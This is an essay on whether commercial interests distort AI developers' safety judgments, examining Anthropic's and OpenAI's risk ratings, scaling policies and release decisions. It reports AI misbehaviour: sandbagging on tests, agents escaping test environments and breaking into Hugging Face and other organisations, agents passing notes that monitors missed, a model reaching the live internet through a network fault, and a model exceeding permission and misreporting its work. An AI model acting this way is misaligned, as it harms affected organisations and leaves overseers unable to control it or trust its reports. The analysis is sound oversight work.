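Findings about what a model tends to do range from simple counts to judgments about its whole character. The share of harmful requests that a model refuses is easy to calculate, but it may not measure safety. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes an example from an Anthropic post on building safety evaluations. A model that refused every conversation about suicide would get a perfect refusal score but would not help a person in a suicidal crisis.

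In tests of security work, without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds for the public, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use tasks more often than any other model tested, and refused malicious ones least often. Anthropic reported both rates, but a company could report only one and describe the same behaviour as either more helpful or less safe.

The post recommends that developers define what they want to measure before testing, compare AI graders with human experts, and report statistical uncertainty. It says that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval [evaluation] behind it". Defining the measure in advance would remove much of the freedom to choose a convenient criterion, but it can't help if the model behaves differently during a test.

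Anthropic looked for one version of this problem, called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. It had another Claude model grade 1,000 transcripts from tests of Opus 4.6 for signs of sandbagging. A researcher reviewed the grader's responses to the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging. Finding none in 1,000 means the true rate is probably below 0.3 percent if the grader catches every case, or below about 3 percent if it catches only one in ten. Anthropic acknowledged that a check like this could miss subtle sandbagging.

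The most general finding in the Opus 5.5 card is that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In July, Anthropic had rated the overall alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 "very low". Anthropic had raised the rating to "low" after incidents involving its models by 1 September, when it published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

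The change was unfavourable to Anthropic, so the rating evidently responds to events. But neither phrase has a number attached, so nobody can tell whether the estimated risk rose by a tenth or tenfold. The rating also doesn't follow directly from test results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced that the model had the best scores yet on the company's automated alignment test, while the overall risk stayed at "low". This is consistent if the rating allows for dangers the test can't detect, but Anthropic must then judge how much weight to give those dangers.

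Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its "low" rating on eight claims. One is that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to run through a model's behaviour without anyone knowing. Anthropic gives four lines of evidence for this claim, and says each suggests that such misalignment is either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts with an even chance that such misalignment exists, and that each "unlikely" line of evidence would reduce this to 20 percent on its own and each "somewhat unlikely" line to 30 percent. Two lines of each kind, all independent, would together reduce the chance to about 1 percent. If all four depend on the same assumption, for example that models don't recognise when they are being tested, the chance may stay near 20 percent. Anthropic says one limitation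 of its assessment is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Another claim is that if this hidden misalignment existed, people would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 percent and "somewhat likely" to mean 80 percent, which gives a 0.2 percent chance of misalignment that nobody contains. A second reader might take them to mean 10 and 50 percent, which gives 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but two readers could accept both claims and still disagree about the danger by a factor of 25.

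It will take a long time to learn from experience which of them is right because, as with the dam, years without a catastrophe would be unsurprising under either estimate. Outsiders could learn more by testing individual steps in the argument. For instance, Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to notice when a model misbehaves inside the company. An outside team could plant examples of misbehaviour and count how many the monitors catch.

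## Whether a model is safe to release

Even if a developer knew exactly what its model could do, it would still have to decide whether to release it. That decision combines five judgments, some of which leave more room for discretion than others.

| Judgment | Standard | Evidence | Feedback | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is each harm? | Fairly clear | Thin, with few or no past cases | From minutes to never | Which dangers to study |
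| Are the safeguards good enough? | Vague | Limited to the attacks that testers try | Quick for common failures | The pass mark |
| How much danger does the model add to what rivals offer? | Depends on the baseline | Mostly hidden inside rival companies | Slow | Which rivals to count |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Vague | Cannot settle the question | None | Very wide |
| Who decides? | Clear | – | – | Mostly the chief executive's |

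Evidence on likelihood is thin partly because of the kind of danger companies worry about. Under its rules for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if, among other things, nobody could cause the same harm as cheaply or on the same scale with tools from 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to put right. Those criteria are sensible, but they select harms that have no track record and that leave little chance to learn from a first mistake.

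Safeguards are easier to test, but someone has to set the pass mark. Before OpenAI releases a model at the "High" level, the lower of its two capability thresholds, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI decides how to measure each safeguard and how well it must perform. If 1,000 people a year ask a model for help with a weapon, a filter that stops 99 percent of them lets ten through, and one that stops 99.9 percent lets one through. Either filter could count as "sufficiently" minimizing the risk. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

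OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm is acceptable. Two directors might agree that a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 5,000 people, which is five expected deaths a year, and still disagree about whether the benefits justify it. No later event could prove either director wrong. If the company had committed to a maximum probability beforehand, outsiders could at least ask whether its own estimate was below that limit.

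At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's recommendation, though the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy. These rules are clear, but they leave the vaguest judgments to people who also have to think about revenue.

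### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". The commitment applied whatever Anthropic's rivals were doing.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February 2026 without that pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping its existing protections against weapons misuse. It recommends that every developer of a sufficiently dangerous model make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard if other developers don't.

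In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- The capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which left it unable to argue strongly that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.
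- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to build the safeguards that more capable models would need. For example, a RAND report describes the security needed to stop the most capable attackers from stealing a model as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

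Anthropic's argument about rivals does more than ambiguity to explain why it dropped the pledge. The company could have kept the pledge and treated unclear cases as dangerous. By its own account, it had already been adding the relevant safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. But Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

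Someone with no stake in Anthropic could accept that argument. But it relies on predictions about what rivals would do and how much Anthropic's absence would matter, and nobody can test those predictions unless Anthropic pauses. It also supports the course that earns Anthropic more money.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must wait until its own safety is at least as good.

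Neither situation covers a close race between companies whose safety is hard to judge from outside. Both promises also require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so when the evidence is poor, neither promise applies and Anthropic may go ahead. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

In version 3.0, a model was highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. According to Anthropic's log of revisions, readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic confirmed that it meant the first, which is the more natural reading but harder for a model to meet. In the survey about Claude Opus 4.6, the median respondent said the model had doubled their output, so under the second reading Anthropic might already have been selling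 a highly capable model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now also says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that its promises don't cover. That leaves the decision entirely to the company.

### Rivals as a reason to relax

OpenAI's rules also take rivals into account. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) described the clause more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk".

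When evidence about a rival is poor, this clause keeps OpenAI's safeguards in place, while Anthropic's promises no longer require a delay. On paper, that makes OpenAI's rule stricter on this point. But rivals can also influence OpenAI's decision when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, because the group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". The framework does not attach the same conditions to that judgment.

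Comparing each model with its rivals can make a large increase in risk look like several small ones. Suppose the models already on the market create a 2 percent chance of a disastrous attack each year, and each new release adds half a percentage point. Six companies could each say truthfully that their model adds only half a point, but together the six releases would raise the chance to 5 percent. A company can also choose a convenient baseline, such as the best model on sale or one that a rival seems about to launch. Anthropic limits this freedom by requiring its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, to approve any risk report that relies heavily on such a comparison. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms.

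OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI also writes the standard for ending the halt. In 2025, it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had already reached it, OpenAI was still rewriting the document, as the Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had, however, suspended a significant amount of Astra-related work until it could meet a tougher security standard, and stopped one kind of training for two weeks.

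No revised framework seems to have appeared by mid-November. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described them as an "aspirational north star". By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before it could move from there to the public.

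### Two readings of flexibility

On the favourable reading, Anthropic has admitted that its thresholds were never as firm as they looked. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, the company changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, according to its log. The change may have been a reasonable correction, but it shows that a company can revise a fixed standard just when it has to meet it. A company that wanted to avoid a pause could also have decided that its model was just below the threshold, much as the tax practitioners reinterpreted their evidence. On this view, publishing a full argument is more honest than pretending to apply a precise test, and it gives outsiders something to dispute.

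The blogger Zvi (thezvi) objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. He argues that a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough. For outsiders, the point of the old safety levels was to make Anthropic keep its promise when this became expensive, or at least admit that it hadn't. He also complains that the new policy doesn't require anything to happen before a release. That is slightly overstated, since the Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant releases, but the policy doesn't set the conditions for that approval.

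Under the old policy, Anthropic had discretion in judging whether a model had crossed a threshold, but the consequence of crossing it was fixed. Now Anthropic has discretion over the consequence too. The change can be an honest response to vague thresholds and still make a commercially convenient decision easier to defend.

The accounting experiments suggest that a loose standard can make people careful if they expect a challenge, so it matters a lot who reviews Anthropic's argument. Under Anthropic's strict conflict-of-interest rules, a reviewing organisation can't have a financial stake in the company, the people doing the review can't have close personal relationships with its staff, and reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on companies like Anthropic for their income. Since April, the trust has also had the power to approve the choice of reviewers and request a review.

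But the policy otherwise requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information a safety researcher would need. Reviewers have 30 days to comment publicly, and Anthropic doesn't have to wait for their comments or follow them. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions. In Gujarat, engineers could compare an auditor's reading with a legal limit, and inaccurate auditors earned less. Anthropic's reviewers have no such limit to apply, and the main penalty for a weak argument is public criticism.

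### Failures that appear within hours

Events in 2026 quickly tested some safety judgments. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that both companies had run these tests without safeguards they use on public versions.

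In September, another OpenAI model found a fault in the network settings during training and used it to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The company stopped the training run after about two and a half hours, Mint reported in *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

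These incidents showed that the companies' containment was not good enough, and neither company could easily argue otherwise. OpenAI has since concluded that it should train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. When it replayed the Hugging Face attack to its new monitors, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied that attack, and a new one could be harder to spot.

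Feedback was slower than the alarm times suggest. Gioino writes that the agents had been passing notes for months before the July attack, and that OpenAI's monitoring at the time failed to flag it.

A rare catastrophe offers much less feedback, as with the dam. Suppose each escape has either a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a disaster. Ten harmless escapes in a year would be unsurprising either way. By counting escapes, a company can learn how well its containment works but almost nothing about which risk it faces. Someone who wants to carry on can point out that the ten escapes did no serious harm, while someone who wants to stop can call the same escapes near misses.

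### A model that OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, from CBS News, quotes its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for how it reported its work to users. According to Mint, the model sometimes continued with a project without permission in tests, and failed to report accurately what it had done. It was also less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, which many customers would have liked. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds.

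The decision probably cost OpenAI money, but it is hard to say how much. The company had introduced two other GPT-6 models the week before and promised more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, so customers still had new products to buy. OpenAI was also spending more on safety. Monitoring and other safeguards added about 20 percent to the computing it needed during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

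A single decision is only weak evidence of whether revenue distorted it. Suppose a disinterested committee would hold back four out of ten borderline models, while a committee swayed by revenue would hold back two. A reader who initially thinks either committee is equally likely to be in charge should, after seeing one model held back, put the chance that the committee is disinterested at 67 percent. If the model is released instead, the reader should put the chance that the committee is swayed by revenue at 57 percent.

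Refusing to release a model can also serve a company's financial interest. Customers dislike a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, and they would have noticed these faults soon after launch. Another incident after the summer's break-ins could also have been expensive. The refusal shows that OpenAI doesn't always put the next launch first, but it reveals less about how the company would judge the risk of a rare catastrophe.

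Earlier in September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. The company treated the model's own alignment as the main safeguard, as Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026) describes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. A committee with no financial interest in the release might have made the same decision.

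### Outside judges and their interests

One way to look for bias is to compare developers' findings with those of people who don't share their stake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, alongside OpenAI's own. Mint reported that AISI found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. According to Gioino, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that the tests developers publish may not represent how they use their models internally.

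None of these comparisons measures how much pay distorts judgment. Outside testers may use different tasks and tools, and often have less time, so money is only one possible reason for a disagreement. Agreement doesn't rule out bias either, because both sides may rely on the same flawed test. A proper measurement would resemble the experiment with 139 auditors. Researchers would give similarly qualified people the same evidence about a model, randomly assign some of them a stake in its release, and compare the two groups' judgments. A developer could more simply ask outsiders to judge the same file as its staff without seeing the staff's conclusions, though the outsiders and staff would differ in more than their pay.

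Outsiders have interests of their own. An evaluator who needs a developer's permission to test the next model may not want to offend it, and a critic who has predicted disaster may not want to be wrong. Chan's co-authors on a recent paper include OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder. People who think the danger is exaggerated can have a stake too. CBS News quotes Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, dismissing "doomsday narratives". It also quotes the venture capitalist David Sacks, who thinks the warnings are turning into a panic.

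Critics also have latitude, because they can read a phrase as vague as "strong argument" uncharitably as easily as others can read it generously. A critic's second opinion is therefore most useful on questions where someone could show the critic was wrong.

### Making developers list their judgment calls

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. But Martino Lena argues that developers still largely decide what counts as safe, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. They don't have to identify these choices as judgment calls.

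In a 2 November opinion piece, she proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life when developers cannot avoid such choices. Developers would have to state what they chose at each point and explain the principles behind it. The Office could compare companies and challenge their choices, but it would not prescribe the answer.

In one of her examples, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities and counted its refusals as successes. This was the cautious choice, because OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal doesn't show whether it could have done the task. Like METR's treatment of cheating, this rule can change a score considerably, and a reader comparing two companies could easily miss a difference in how they count refusals. In another example, Anthropic didn't let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, then committed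 a few days later to placing outside evaluators inside the company.

The proposal addresses a problem seen in the hiring experiments, where each choice of criterion looked reasonable and the bias showed only across many decisions. With a common list, the Office could see whether a company changed its rule for refusals when a new model came close to a threshold. Developers would also have less choice over which judgment calls to mention.

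A company could still give a respectable reason for a choice it had made for money. The list would offer more protection if developers had to record some of their choices before they saw the test results, as the participants in *Constructed Criteria* did with their hiring standards. The list could also create false reassurance, since auditors who had completed a disclosure checklist became more lenient. Someone would still need to check whether the stated reasons matched the work. The EU safety teams that Hungary has proposed placing inside the companies could do this.
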